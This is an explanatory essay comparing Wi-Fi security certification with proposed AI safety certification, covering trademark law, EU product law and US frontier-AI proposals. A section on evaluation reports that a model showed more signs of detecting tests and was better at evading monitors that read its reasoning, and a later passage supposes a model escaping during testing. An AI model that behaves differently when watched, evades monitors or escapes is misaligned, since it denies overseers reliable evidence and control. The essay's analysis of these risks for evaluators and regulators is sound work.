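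The 802.11n standard required devices to accept aggregated packets but made it optional to protect the flag that marks a packet as aggregated. In "Fragment and Forge" (2021), Mathy Vanhoef found that none of the devices he tested had this protection, and he concluded that adopting it earlier would have prevented the aggregation attack. A certifier can require what a standard leaves optional, and the Wi-Fi Alliance could have required this protection years before anyone published an attack.

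The other two design flaws concerned fragmentation, in which a device splits a large packet into pieces. Receivers did not have to check that all the pieces had been encrypted with the same key, or delete leftover pieces when they moved to another network. An attacker could use either flaw to combine pieces from different packets and steal data.

Vanhoef tested 75 combinations of devices, operating systems and network cards, and all were vulnerable to at least one attack. Many also had programming mistakes. Of the 68 that supported fragmentation, 53 accepted unencrypted data in some form on a protected network, and 11 of those accepted even ordinary unencrypted packets. He had suggested in 2017 that the Alliance check for this fault. His paper does not record which devices were certified or when, but a laboratory could have caught the fault with a very simple test.

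He gave two reasons why the design flaws had gone unnoticed for so long. First, researchers did not regard aggregation and fragmentation as part of Wi-Fi's cryptography, so nobody had analysed them rigorously. Even a later mathematical proof that the KRACK fixes worked left out both features. Second, standard network software overwrote parts of the test packets, so an attack could fail for that reason alone and the tester would wrongly conclude that the device was safe.

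The Wi-Fi Alliance thanked Vanhoef for reporting the flaws in advance, which gave manufacturers time to prepare updates. He also released a tool that covers more than 45 test cases.

The three sets of flaws needed different kinds of test:

| Flaw | Main cause | A test that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| KRACK | The standard | Repeat the third message and see whether the packet counter resets |
| Dragonblood, password leak | The standard's password step | Measure time and memory use for many passwords |
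| Dragonblood, false network | A missing check in software | Send an invalid number during the handshake |
| FragAttacks, aggregation | The standard, which left protection optional | Switch the flag in an encrypted packet |
| FragAttacks, unencrypted data | Missing checks in software | Send unencrypted packets to a protected device |

Each of the five tests is easy to specify once someone has discovered the attack it covers. A security certificate is therefore good evidence that a product resists the attacks that were on the test list when the laboratory tested it, and weak evidence that it resists any others.

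### What an AI safety test can certify

A laboratory can test a router against a specification that describes correct behaviour, but no comparable document defines safe behaviour for a general-purpose AI model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Nguyen has worked on this as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST.

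#### No agreed pass mark

An evaluator can ask a model for help with a cyberattack 3,000 times, in different ways, and measure its failure rate. Somebody must then decide what rate is acceptable.

A model that passes every test may still give harmful help in use. If a model gives harmful help once in every 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that it gives none in 3,000 independent attempts is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Evaluators who see no failures in those attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million similar requests from the public could produce 1,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, but an attacker will look for requests that get harmful help.

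Nguyen and colleagues complain that published results often leave out their uncertainty. A certificate should give the number of test attempts and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. The acceptable rate should depend on the harm a failure could cause. One wrong answer in 1,000 may be tolerable in a tool that summarises meetings, but not in a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

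#### Benchmarks that wear out

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, saturate. Once almost every model scores near the maximum, the test no longer separates safer models from riskier ones. A developer may also have trained a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, in which case a high score mostly reflects memorization.

A Wi-Fi test remains informative even when manufacturers design products specifically to pass it. A router built to pass the handshake test performs the handshake correctly, which is what the Alliance wanted. An AI safety test can become less informative when developers train for it, because a model trained to refuse 500 known harmful requests may have learned little about refusing others.

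Evaluators therefore need to write new questions regularly and keep some of them secret. This limits the open review that Vanhoef and Ronen wanted. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the scoring rules and all retired questions, while keeping current questions from developers. Every certificate should name the version of the test, so that a buyer can check whether evaluators still trust that version.

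#### Models that change after testing

According to Nguyen and colleagues, certification at a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements. A developer can change what a model can do by training it further, but also without retraining it. Suppose an evaluator tests a model that can only write text, and a month later the developer connects it to a web browser and a customer's bank account. The model's mistakes can now move the customer's money, a risk the evaluator's test didn't cover.

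A certificate should therefore cover a named version together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. The developer also needs to keep a copy of exactly what the evaluator tested, or nobody will be able to tell later whether a fault is new.

#### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests work only if a model behaves roughly the same way during the test and afterwards. A model that can detect an evaluation might behave better during it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report on the model, reports that it showed more signs of detecting evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

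This makes a good test result less reassuring, though it does not show that the model behaves worse in ordinary use. Evaluators can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks, with ordinary details and no obvious trap. They can also run the same task with and without hints that it is a test. If the model behaves much better with the hints, evaluators should not rely on its score.

Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitoring a model after release may therefore not fully make up for weak testing beforehand.

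### Certifying the process instead

Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying processes and continuous monitoring rather than "snapshots", meaning one model's result on one benchmark at one time. Independent evaluators would still test models, but early results would carry only provisional confidence, and the standards body would have a formal duty to revise its methods as the science improves.

An assessor might check which tests staff repeat after a change and how quickly a report of harm reaches somebody who can stop a release. The assessor could then pick several past incidents and trace what the company actually did. These questions have clearer answers than the question of whether a model is safe, and the answers still apply when a new version comes out.

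The main objection to certifying a process is that an approved process can still produce an unsafe model. A company may follow every written procedure and miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. WPA2's handshake had a published design and a proof, yet its flaw survived for about 14 years. A process certificate also gives managers a reason to produce good records, which is easier than making a model safe. Monitoring often detects harm only after it has happened, and if users download the model, the developer may not see the harm at all.

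A scheme could answer much of this objection by requiring both kinds of evidence. Before releasing a new model, the developer would need a certified process and would also have to show that the model stays within fixed limits on a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Vanhoef recommends something similar for Wi-Fi devices. He would consider a device secure only if its code contains explicit checks against an attack and practical tests confirm that the checks work.

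### Rules for keeping a certificate valid

A phone certified for WPA2 in 2016 may never have received the KRACK patch, but it is still certified because a Wi-Fi certificate lasts for the life of the equipment. The Wi-Fi Alliance did not mention suspending any certificates in its statement on KRACK or its answers on Dragonblood. It told users to look for updates from the manufacturer. An AI scheme needs stricter rules, and they should be in place before the first certificate is issued.

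#### Events that reopen a certificate

| Event | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model or changes its tools or safeguards | Repeat the tests that the change could affect, before release |
| Somebody publishes an attack that works on the model | The developer fixes it and an evaluator retests within a fixed number of days |
| The model contributes to serious harm | An evaluator investigates and checks similar uses |
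| The model behaves differently in use than it did in testing | Repeat the whole assessment with more realistic tests |
| Evaluators stop trusting a test | Retest with its replacement, soonest for the most dangerous uses |

A developer that makes a small change, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a model's instructions, should only have to record it. An evaluator should check a sample of these records, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

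The scheme also needs a plan for a flaw that affects every certified product, as KRACK did. Suspending them all at once would leave customers with no certified products and might push them towards uncertified ones. A common deadline for repairs is usually better, unless the flaw could cause severe harm before the developers can repair it.

#### Expiry

An expiry date forces someone to look at a product again even if nobody has reported a problem. Twelve months is a sensible maximum for an AI certificate, with less time for the most capable models. A certificate should also expire early if evaluators withdraw the test it mainly depends on.

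Certificates that expire sooner require more evaluators. If 40 models have certificates that last a year, evaluators must complete 40 full assessments a year. Six-month certificates require 80. If each model also has two changes a year that need a retest, the 80 retests bring the total to 160, although some of them will be small. A regulator should include this work when it calculates whether there are enough evaluators for a mandatory date.

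#### Suspension

The certifier should be able to suspend a certificate quickly, on reasonable evidence of serious danger, without first proving exactly what went wrong. The developer should get a hearing within days, and the suspension should lapse unless the certifier confirms it by a set date. Where possible, the certifier should suspend certification only for the dangerous function. If a model misuses its access to bank accounts, for example, the developer can remove that access while customers keep using the model for translation.

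A public register should show the current status of every certificate, the version it covers and the reason for any suspension. A hospital that bought a certified tool in January needs to know if the certifier suspended the certificate in March.

#### A duty to report faults

The Wi-Fi Alliance encourages people to report vulnerabilities responsibly. An AI scheme should make reporting compulsory for developers and evaluators, with a short deadline for serious faults. The duty should cover near misses and faults that a developer finds in its own tests, since other developers may have the same problem.

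Some reports will have to stay confidential for a while. Vanhoef began telling manufacturers about KRACK in July 2017, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such warnings, sent a wider notice at the end of August. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system released their fix that month, well before the public announcement in October. Vanhoef had agreed to this but later regretted it, because someone could have worked out the attack from the fix while other products were still vulnerable. Certifiers should set a common date for publishing each fault, and bring the date forward if attackers are already exploiting the fault.

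Outside researchers also need permission to test certified models and protection from legal action if they follow the reporting rules. Researchers outside the certification laboratories found KRACK, Dragonblood and FragAttacks. Vanhoef found KRACK by chance while checking code for a different paper.

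## A trademark licence compared with a statute

Suspending a certificate pressures a company only if the company loses something it values. A manufacturer that misses a Wi-Fi Alliance deadline can't put the logo on new products, under the terms of the trademark licence it signed, but if it misses a deadline in EU product law it can be barred from selling the product, whether or not it signed anything. Wi-Fi devices make a good comparison because EU law has regulated their security since August 2025, so the same router can face both kinds of deadline.

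### What US law requires of a certifier

An ordinary trademark, such as Nike, shows which company a product comes from, while a certification mark shows that the product meets somebody else's standard. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023) defines a certification mark as one that a person other than its owner uses to certify the origin, material, quality, accuracy or other characteristics of goods or services. Rubin (2019), in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, counted about 5,000 certification marks in force in the US, compared with roughly 2.1 million trademarks.

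The owner of a certification mark has to follow rules that do not apply to Nike. Under 15 U.S.C. 1064(5), which GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, reproduces, the owner can lose the registration at any time if it:

- does not control how others use the mark
- makes or markets goods that carry the mark
- lets others use the mark for something other than certification
- "discriminately refuses" to certify goods that meet its standard

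The duty of control gives the Wi-Fi Alliance a legal reason to train its laboratories and require retesting after material changes. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer, 2017) mentions a "Made in USA" certifier that fell short of this duty because it did not check where the businesses using its mark made their goods.

Because of the ban on unfair refusals, the Alliance cannot turn away one company's WPA2 router while its standard accepts WPA2 from everybody else. To stop certifying such routers, it has to change the standard for all manufacturers, which in practice means announcing a date. The owner of an AI mark would be in the same position. If it came to distrust a developer whose model had passed every test, it could safely refuse a certificate only under a rule already in its standard, such as a duty to report incidents.

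The Alliance still keeps some discretion. Under its certification process, staff grant a certificate if testing was successful and they find no other reason to withhold it.

The ban on selling certified goods applies to the owner of a mark but not to the owner's members. The Wi-Fi Alliance makes no routers, but its members do, and they decide what the mark requires. According to the Alliance's *Membership Benefits* page, each company in the main membership classes has one vote in the technical groups. Implementers, which can certify only products based on already certified equipment, have no vote there. An association of companies that sell AI models could likewise own a mark and let every member use it, though no single company could own one and put it on its own models.

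The penalty for breaking these rules is also weak. Rubin points out that US trademark law gives a wrongly rejected company no right to sue the certifier for damages or to make it issue the certificate. The company or the Federal Trade Commission can only ask the trademark office to cancel the mark, which does little for a manufacturer that wants the mark on its products.

### How the Alliance registers and licenses its mark

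The Alliance has used the name Wi-Fi CERTIFIED since March 2000. It applied for the current registration in September 2022 and received it in December 2023, according to trademarkregistration.app's *WI-FI CERTIFIED* page. Every certification mark's registration includes a certification statement, which describes what the mark certifies. The statement for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED refers to "industry-agreed standards" that cover security, how well products work together and some more specialised functions.

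The Alliance also owns an older registration for the word Wi-Fi alone, whose statement mentions only interoperability standards. Mondaq's *SMART WIFI Confusable With WI-FI Certification Mark, Says TTAB* reports that in 2019 the US trademark appeal board refused to register "Smart WiFi" for a phone app because people might confuse it with the Alliance's mark. Trademark law therefore helps the Alliance against companies that use its name misleadingly, but not against a manufacturer that ignores the certification scheme.

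A manufacturer that skips Wi-Fi certification can still sell its products and advertise the technology in them. *Is Wi-Fi Alliance certification mandatory?*, a help page from Tuya, which supplies smart-device technology, tells customers that they can sell wireless products without certification. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Brand Style Guide* (2023) lets anyone use names such as "Wi-Fi 6" and "WPA3" to describe a product that contains the technology. It reserves the Wi-Fi CERTIFIED logo and phrases such as "Wi-Fi approved" and "Wi-Fi compliant" for certified products. An uncertified router can therefore carry the words "Wi-Fi 6 with WPA3" on its box, and many shoppers would not notice that the logo was missing.

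The Alliance would have found it hard to reserve the term "WPA3" for certified products. When it applied to register "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED WPA3", the USPTO's *Nonfinal Office Action* (2020) found that "WPA3" merely described a feature of the goods. The office asked the Alliance to give up any exclusive claim to the term. An AI certifier should expect the same problem with a mark such as "Certified Safe AI". To stop others from using its name, it needs an invented one.

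A company that wants the logo signs a Certification Mark License Agreement with the Wi-Fi Alliance, a California nonprofit mutual benefit corporation (Law Insider, *Wi-Fi Alliance Certification Mark License Agreement*, 2013). The style guide also requires the company to be a member, get the product through testing, and publish the product's record in the Alliance's database. The publication requirement seems to be newer than the Alliance's 2020 process, which made publication optional.

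If a company's membership ends, it must stop using the mark, even on products that passed certification. This is a serious threat to a manufacturer with 200 certified models, but a company that sells one cheap router online may only have to reprint the box.

### Does the law regulate certifiers too little?

Fromer mainly criticises US law for letting certifiers keep their standards vague and change them without oversight. A certifier can then favour some businesses while appearing to apply the same rule to all.

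One of her examples is a New York restaurant called Jezebel, which had to change its name before a leading kosher certifier would approve it. The registered standard concerned rabbinical supervision of the food and did not mention names. Another is the "Swiss Made" mark for watches. Its registered standard requires only that a watch originate in Switzerland, but the Swiss authorities raised the share of a watch's value that had to be Swiss. Smaller Swiss watchmakers said the change shut them out for the benefit of larger ones.

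The Wi-Fi mark has the same feature, since "industry-agreed standards" for security could mean WPA2, WPA3 or something the Alliance has yet to write. This let the Alliance raise its security requirement three times without asking the trademark office for permission. It would also let the largest members choose a requirement that suited their own chips, or a date that smaller rivals could not meet. There seems to be no public complaint that they did so with WPA, WPA2 or WPA3.

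Fromer also worries that buyers misunderstand what a mark means, especially when the standard changes but the logo stays the same. Routers certified for WPA3 in 2018 and 2021, for example, met different requirements under the same name.

She proposes regulating certifiers' procedures. Certifiers would have to publish their standards, give reasons for their decisions and let affected businesses comment on changes, and someone would audit a random sample of decisions. Competition authorities would watch certifiers with market power. She opposes having the government write the standards, citing organic food as a warning. Congress passed a law in 1990 to create a national organic standard, but the Department of Agriculture took more than a decade to issue detailed rules. Critics soon complained that the rules were out of date and that shoppers misunderstood them.

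Other scholars view private certifiers more favourably. Jonathan Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* stresses how large and long-lived they are. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products for fire and electrical safety, dates from 1894, and in 2009 it authorised its mark on 20 billion items from more than 66,000 manufacturers. Fromer describes Barnett as arguing that certifiers often choose to be nonprofits because managers who cannot keep the profits have less reason to please the companies that pay for certificates. She replies that a nonprofit still wants revenue, and that large clients bring in more of it. Her reply is especially strong for the Wi-Fi Alliance, because it is a mutual benefit corporation and exists to serve its members.

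Rubin, whose article responds in part to hers, thinks the law is too strict, at least for state governments. He accepts that its rules suit private certifiers. But a state may have policy reasons to refuse a product that meets its written standard. Alaska probably broke the rule against unfair refusals when it declined to put its "Alaska Grown" mark on locally grown marijuana for fear of losing federal money. Trademark law also forbids an owner to "alter materially" what its certification statement covers, so a state that writes a detailed statement may be unable to update it.

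Rubin suggests that a state such as California could lead in certifying emerging technologies. A state that created an AI safety mark would want a broad certification statement, perhaps one that refers to the current version of a named public standard, so that it could update the tests every few months. Fromer's procedural rules would limit the abuse that a broad statement makes possible, and a certifier could adopt most of them voluntarily from the start.

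### How EU law now regulates Wi-Fi devices

In October 2021 the European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30, which adds security requirements to the EU's general law on radio equipment. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, so the UK government explains the requirements in its factsheet *Regulation (EU) 2022/30*. An internet-connected radio device must not harm the network. It must protect any personal data it handles, and if it can transfer money, it must have features that guard against fraud. Toys, childcare products and wearable devices that handle personal data must protect that data even if they never connect to the internet.

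These requirements are broader and less specific than the Alliance's. The regulation does not name WPA3 or any other Wi-Fi protocol. A manufacturer cannot assume that a router with a WPA3 certificate complies, because the Alliance's tests do not cover everything a router does with its owner's data.

The technical detail is in three European standards, EN 18031-1 to EN 18031-3, one for each requirement. The regulation was due to apply from August 2024, but the IoT Security Foundation's *European Union Radio Equipment Directive EU RED Executive Brief* (2025) says the Commission moved the date to 1 August 2025 to give the standards organisations more time. The Commission did not formally recognise the standards until 2025, so manufacturers had at most seven months to use them before the new date. Without the postponement, manufacturers would have had to comply before any recognised standard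 existed.

The European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* confirms that the Commission listed the standards "with some restrictions". Think WIoT's *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment*, a trade press report, explains that manufacturers can use the standards to declare their own products compliant only if they keep within four restrictions. Otherwise they normally need an outside assessor, called a notified body. A standard can therefore be available before the deadline and still leave some manufacturers looking for an assessor at short notice.

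The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the radio regulation from 11 December 2027, the day the Cyber Resilience Act begins to apply in full. The Act includes all the elements of the radio requirements. Authorities can still act after that date against non-compliant devices that went on sale between August 2025 and 10 December 2027. Manufacturers had 45 months from the radio regulation's adoption to prepare for rules that will apply for about 28 months, although work done for the old rules should help them meet the new ones.

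The August 2025 date also covers more products than the Alliance's did. EU product law normally treats each unit separately, so from that date a manufacturer could not keep producing an older router that failed the new requirements. The Alliance was more lenient because it exempted models already certified, as is the AI Act, which exempts identical units of an existing system.

### What an authority can do to a company

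The basic sanction in EU product law is exclusion from the market. A router manufacturer has to complete a conformity assessment and affix the CE mark before the first sale. If the router doesn't comply, a national authority can order corrections, stop sales or require a recall.

Importers and distributors have duties too. An importer must make sure that the manufacturer has met its obligations, so an authority can act against the importer even if the manufacturer is on another continent and does not respond. A licence with the Alliance binds only the company that signed it.

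Breaking these laws can also lead to fines. EU countries set their own penalties for breaches of the radio rules. Under Article 64 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that breaks the main security requirements will face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the limit for providers of high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower figure applies.

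Authorities can look for faults without waiting for a complaint. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, covers both radio equipment and AI systems. It lets inspectors demand documents, visit premises unannounced and buy products without revealing who they are. The Alliance can retrieve a tested sample from a laboratory for an audit, but the manufacturer chose which sample to send.

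Under the same EU law, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting, unless the matter is urgent, and must explain how to challenge the decision under national law. The Alliance, by contrast, has "final authority" over certificates. Its published process gives members an email address for concerns but describes no appeal to anyone outside the organisation.

These powers have little effect unless authorities use them. In Northern Ireland, the radio requirements took effect on 1 August 2025, before the UK government had made the rules needed to enforce them. In a factsheet last updated that December, the government said it still intended to make those rules and that authorities would concentrate on advice at first. During those months, the Alliance could probably have withdrawn its logo from a product sooner than the government could have stopped the product's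 sale.

| | Wi-Fi CERTIFIED | EU security law for radio equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that sign the licence | Everyone who makes, imports or distributes covered devices for the EU market |
| Who writes the rule | The Alliance, with its members voting | The Commission, with technical detail from standards organisations |
| Speed of change | About 10 months' notice for WPA, at least 13 for WPA2 and WPA3 | 45 months from adoption to start, including a one-year postponement |
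| Sanctions | Loss of the logo | Bans on sale, recalls and fines |
| Appeal | None described outside the Alliance | National courts |
| Liability | The member answers to the Alliance for misuse of the mark | The manufacturer takes legal responsibility for compliance |
| Reach across borders | Wherever members sell, by contract | All sales in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based |

The difference in speed shown in the table may partly reflect scope, not just private versus public rule-making, because the Alliance asked for much less. It required one set of Wi-Fi features, while the EU regulation covers toys, watches and payment devices as well as routers. The gap of more than two years is still large, and it would matter more for AI, where a requirement could be obsolete before it took effect.

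Neither system offers an injured person much direct help. Someone who loses money through a hacked router cannot use US certification mark law to recover it from the Alliance, and an EU fine goes to the state. Victims usually rely on general liability law. The EU has updated its liability law through Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, in products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A breach of mandatory safety rules can help the victim prove that a product was defective.

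Statutes also differ between jurisdictions, which complicates compliance. A company that sells a CE-marked router in Great Britain must also follow separate British rules, which ban easily guessed default passwords and require the manufacturer to say how long it will provide security updates. An AI developer could similarly face overlapping deadlines in Europe, Britain and several US states. A single mark recognised worldwide would be simpler, but only for developers that chose to seek it.

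### Why manufacturers wanted the mark

The Alliance's deadlines influenced manufacturers through buyers' choices. John Greiner, the chief technology officer of a legal aid organisation in New York, told Nobel in 2005 that he checked for the Wi-Fi sticker to make sure a device supported WPA. He said it "helps me screen out certain products more quickly". A manufacturer whose device lacked the sticker would have lost that sale before Greiner compared prices or speeds.

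Greiner cared about security, but most buyers mainly wanted a laptop and a router that would connect to each other. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Programs* page begins with products from different manufacturers working well together, and tells shops and internet providers to expect consistent performance. In 2003, the Alliance added security to the conditions for a mark that buyers already wanted for compatibility, so manufacturers that wanted to advertise compatibility also had to provide security.

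The mark's falling price suggests that its appeal is limited. In January 2026 the Alliance cut the licence fee for certifying a new product at a laboratory from $5,000 to $750, and the fee for QuickTrack, which lets some manufacturers do their own testing, from $7,500 to $750. It may have been trying to win back manufacturers that no longer thought the logo was worth the money. A useful side effect is that manufacturers have less reason to keep reusing old designs, because the fee for certifying a copy of an older product rose from $600 to $750, the same as for a new design. Laboratory charges still make a new design more expensive to certify.

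#### Why the analogy is weakest here

A router that won't connect inconveniences its buyer, but much of the harm from unsafe AI falls on other people. If an employer buys a recruitment tool that ranks applicants unfairly, the applicants suffer. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the attack can harm patients who may never have heard of the model's developer. Buyers therefore have much less reason to insist on an AI safety mark than on a mark showing that two devices will work together.

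A simple calculation shows why this matters. A company that cares only about profit will meet a safety requirement if

m + p × F > c

where m is the extra profit from carrying the mark, p is the chance that an authority catches a violation, F is what the company would then lose, and c is the cost of meeting the requirement. The harm to other people appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the requirement would cost a developer €5 million and prevent €50 million of harm to people who are not its customers, while the mark would bring in €1 million of extra profit. With a voluntary mark, the penalty F is zero, so the developer would lose €4 million by complying and will refuse, even though the harm is ten times the cost. If a statute gives the developer a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed €20 million (€4 million ÷ 0.2) before complying becomes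 cheaper.

The AI Act allows a fine of €20 million only for a company with a worldwide turnover of about €670 million or more. A smaller developer would face a lower maximum fine, so the threat of losing the EU market would have to provide the rest of the incentive. Real companies also care about their reputations and about doing the right thing, but a deadline has to be effective even for those that care least about either.

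### Could somebody else create the demand?

One answer to this objection is that governments, insurers and the online marketplaces through which cloud companies sell AI models could refuse uncertified products, even when they are not at risk themselves. If enough of them did, developers would need the mark as much as router makers did.

The best evidence for government purchasing comes from Energy Star, the US Environmental Protection Agency's certification mark for energy-efficient products. In 1993, Executive Order 12845 directed federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star requirements. Rubin cites research from 2000 which found that almost every manufacturer was taking part in the office equipment programme. He also cites the agency's estimate that Energy Star prevented more than 283 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2014. Most people who benefited from the lower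 emissions had not bought the equipment, so a voluntary mark can reduce harm to people other than the buyers.

Energy Star had two advantages that an AI safety mark would lack. Buyers of an efficient printer save money on electricity, so they have a selfish reason to choose it. A laboratory can also measure a printer's power use in an afternoon, but nobody can yet measure the safety of a general-purpose model with similar confidence.

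*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares several ways of enforcing security standards on AI developers. It draws on expert interviews and a study of seven existing US schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It rates the likelihood of compliance as high under a government mandate, medium if the government requires certification only from its own suppliers, and medium-low if the industry runs the scheme itself.

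Mitch and colleagues object to relying on government purchasing because developers can decline to sell to the government, so officials would have to keep the requirements mild enough to attract them. An industry scheme has the same problem to a greater degree, because a company that stays out risks only its reputation. But they also see advantages in an industry scheme, because engineers who help to write a requirement know what is practical, and companies may take their own rules more seriously. These ratings are informed judgements, since no AI scheme has yet run long enough to test them. They also cover only the protection of models from theft and tampering, which is one part of AI safety.

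Insurers have created demand for certification before. UL takes its name from the insurance underwriters who supported its early work. They had good reason to, because they paid when a badly wired building burned down. The card industry's ban on WEP worked similarly, since card companies and banks had to deal with the fraud when thieves broke into a shop's network. In both cases, an organisation with money at stake could set conditions for people who wanted its services.

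An AI insurer could offer a hospital cheaper cover if its diagnostic software were certified. The hospital would then look for certified software even if it had little interest in AI safety. This approach depends on liability law, because insurers care only about harm their customers may have to pay for. It also depends on claims data. Fire insurers had data on many fires, but an insurer cannot learn from experience how often a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay.

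Film classification is the closest parallel for marketplaces. The Motion Picture Association's ratings are certification marks, and Fromer describes how they can determine whether cinemas will show a film. A producer who dislikes the ratings still needs a rating if the large cinema chains insist on one. A few cloud companies could do the same for AI by refusing to list uncertified models. Their refusal would reach many business customers quickly, without a new law.

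It would also give a private certifier the kind of power that worries Fromer most. In one of her examples, an independent film received a more restrictive rating while, according to its producer, gorier films from other companies did not. Small AI developers might make the same complaint, especially because some cloud companies sell their own models or have invested in leading developers. If marketplaces make a certificate necessary in practice, the certifier should have to give reasons for its decisions and allow an independent appeal, as a public authority would.

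These buyers could do little about a developer that uses a dangerous model only inside its own company or publishes a model's weights for free, because there is no sale to refuse. The people most likely to misuse a model are also the least likely to look for a safety mark. A voluntary mark could work reasonably well for business software whose faults cost the buyer money, such as accounting tools, but preventing severe harm to people other than the buyer requires a statute. The statute can still leave the testing to private evaluators, as some US proposals of 2026 would.

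#### A robot mark modelled on Wi-Fi

At least one proposal, Wang's *AI Robot Mark Certification Model*, describes a mark for robots that follows what he calls the Wi-Fi Alliance precedent. Anyone could read and use the technical specification for free, without becoming a member. To use the mark, a manufacturer would have its robot tested and pay a fee that only covered costs. These terms should help small manufacturers, and making the standard public answers one of Fromer's criticisms.

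Wang divides the specification into seven layers and offers several levels of certification. The "Core" profile covers the three lowest layers, the "Full" profile adds a fourth and the "Safe" profile adds a fifth. A robot could apparently earn the mark at the Core or Full level without meeting the requirements that the Safe profile adds. The Wi-Fi Alliance, by contrast, made security a condition of its basic mark in 2003. If safety is optional, manufacturers can leave it out and still advertise the compatibility that buyers want.

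The proposal doesn't set a mandatory date, and it would be too early to do so. The Alliance had been certifying products for three years before it required WPA, and by then buyers recognised the logo. A robot mark would also have to become worth having before its owner set such a requirement. If Wang's scheme succeeds, its owner could copy the more useful part of the Wi-Fi precedent and announce a date after which every new certificate would require the Safe profile.

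## US proposals for certifying frontier AI models

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to have frontier models tested or certified before release. An executive order that President Trump signed in June sets up a government review that is voluntary for developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Congress has not passed, would make the largest developers hire outside evaluators.

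The other main designs exist only as proposals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certificates that would protect developers from some lawsuits. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body whose tests would be voluntary at first. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

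| Design | Who tests | Who sets the standard | What failure leads to | Date or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's opt-in certificates | Private certifiers with a government licence | Each certifier | Loss of protection from some lawsuits | The developer's decision to join |
| June executive order | Federal government | Federal agencies, in a classified process | Nothing under the order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
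| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body | Nothing at first, later no US release | When the tests prove "effective and robust" |
| Amodei's compulsory testing | Qualified third parties | Presumably a federal agency, as in aviation | The government may block or withdraw the model | A compute threshold |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent verification organizations | Congress and the Commerce Department, with evaluators proposing methods | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if danger is imminent | One year after the first evaluator with capacity gets a licence |

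### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball's plan is the closest to the Wi-Fi mark because joining is voluntary. A legislature would create a commission, which would license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety and security standards and undergo an annual audit.

In return, the developer would not face tort claims (private lawsuits over harm) when someone else misuses its model. If a fraudster used a certified model to cheat a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped during internal testing. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

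Ball compares AI with the telephone network, noting that people defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise write the first AI safety rules. But an AI developer has more control over misuse than a phone company does, because it can train a model to refuse a fraudster's request.

The protection is valuable only if developers think they could lose lawsuits. Suppose, using invented figures, that certification costs $5 million a year and a developer estimates a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion misuse case. The protection is then worth about $10 million a year, so the developer should join. If courts began rejecting such cases, the developer would have no financial reason to stay. The plan therefore works only if uncertified developers can still face the lawsuits that Ball considers harmful.

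Competing certifiers might attract clients by being lenient. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of all its clients at once. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient with careless ones. Ball admits this penalty is crude. It would probably fail if one certifier had certified most of the leading developers, because the commission would hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits on the same day.

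Ball also describes a weaker version in which the full protection covers only smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. This version looks better for frontier models because, under the full exemption, victims of the worst disasters might have nobody to sue who could afford to pay.

### The voluntary federal review

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review of models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

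A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. These partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so the government's 30 days may end well before the public launch. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a May draft of the order allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

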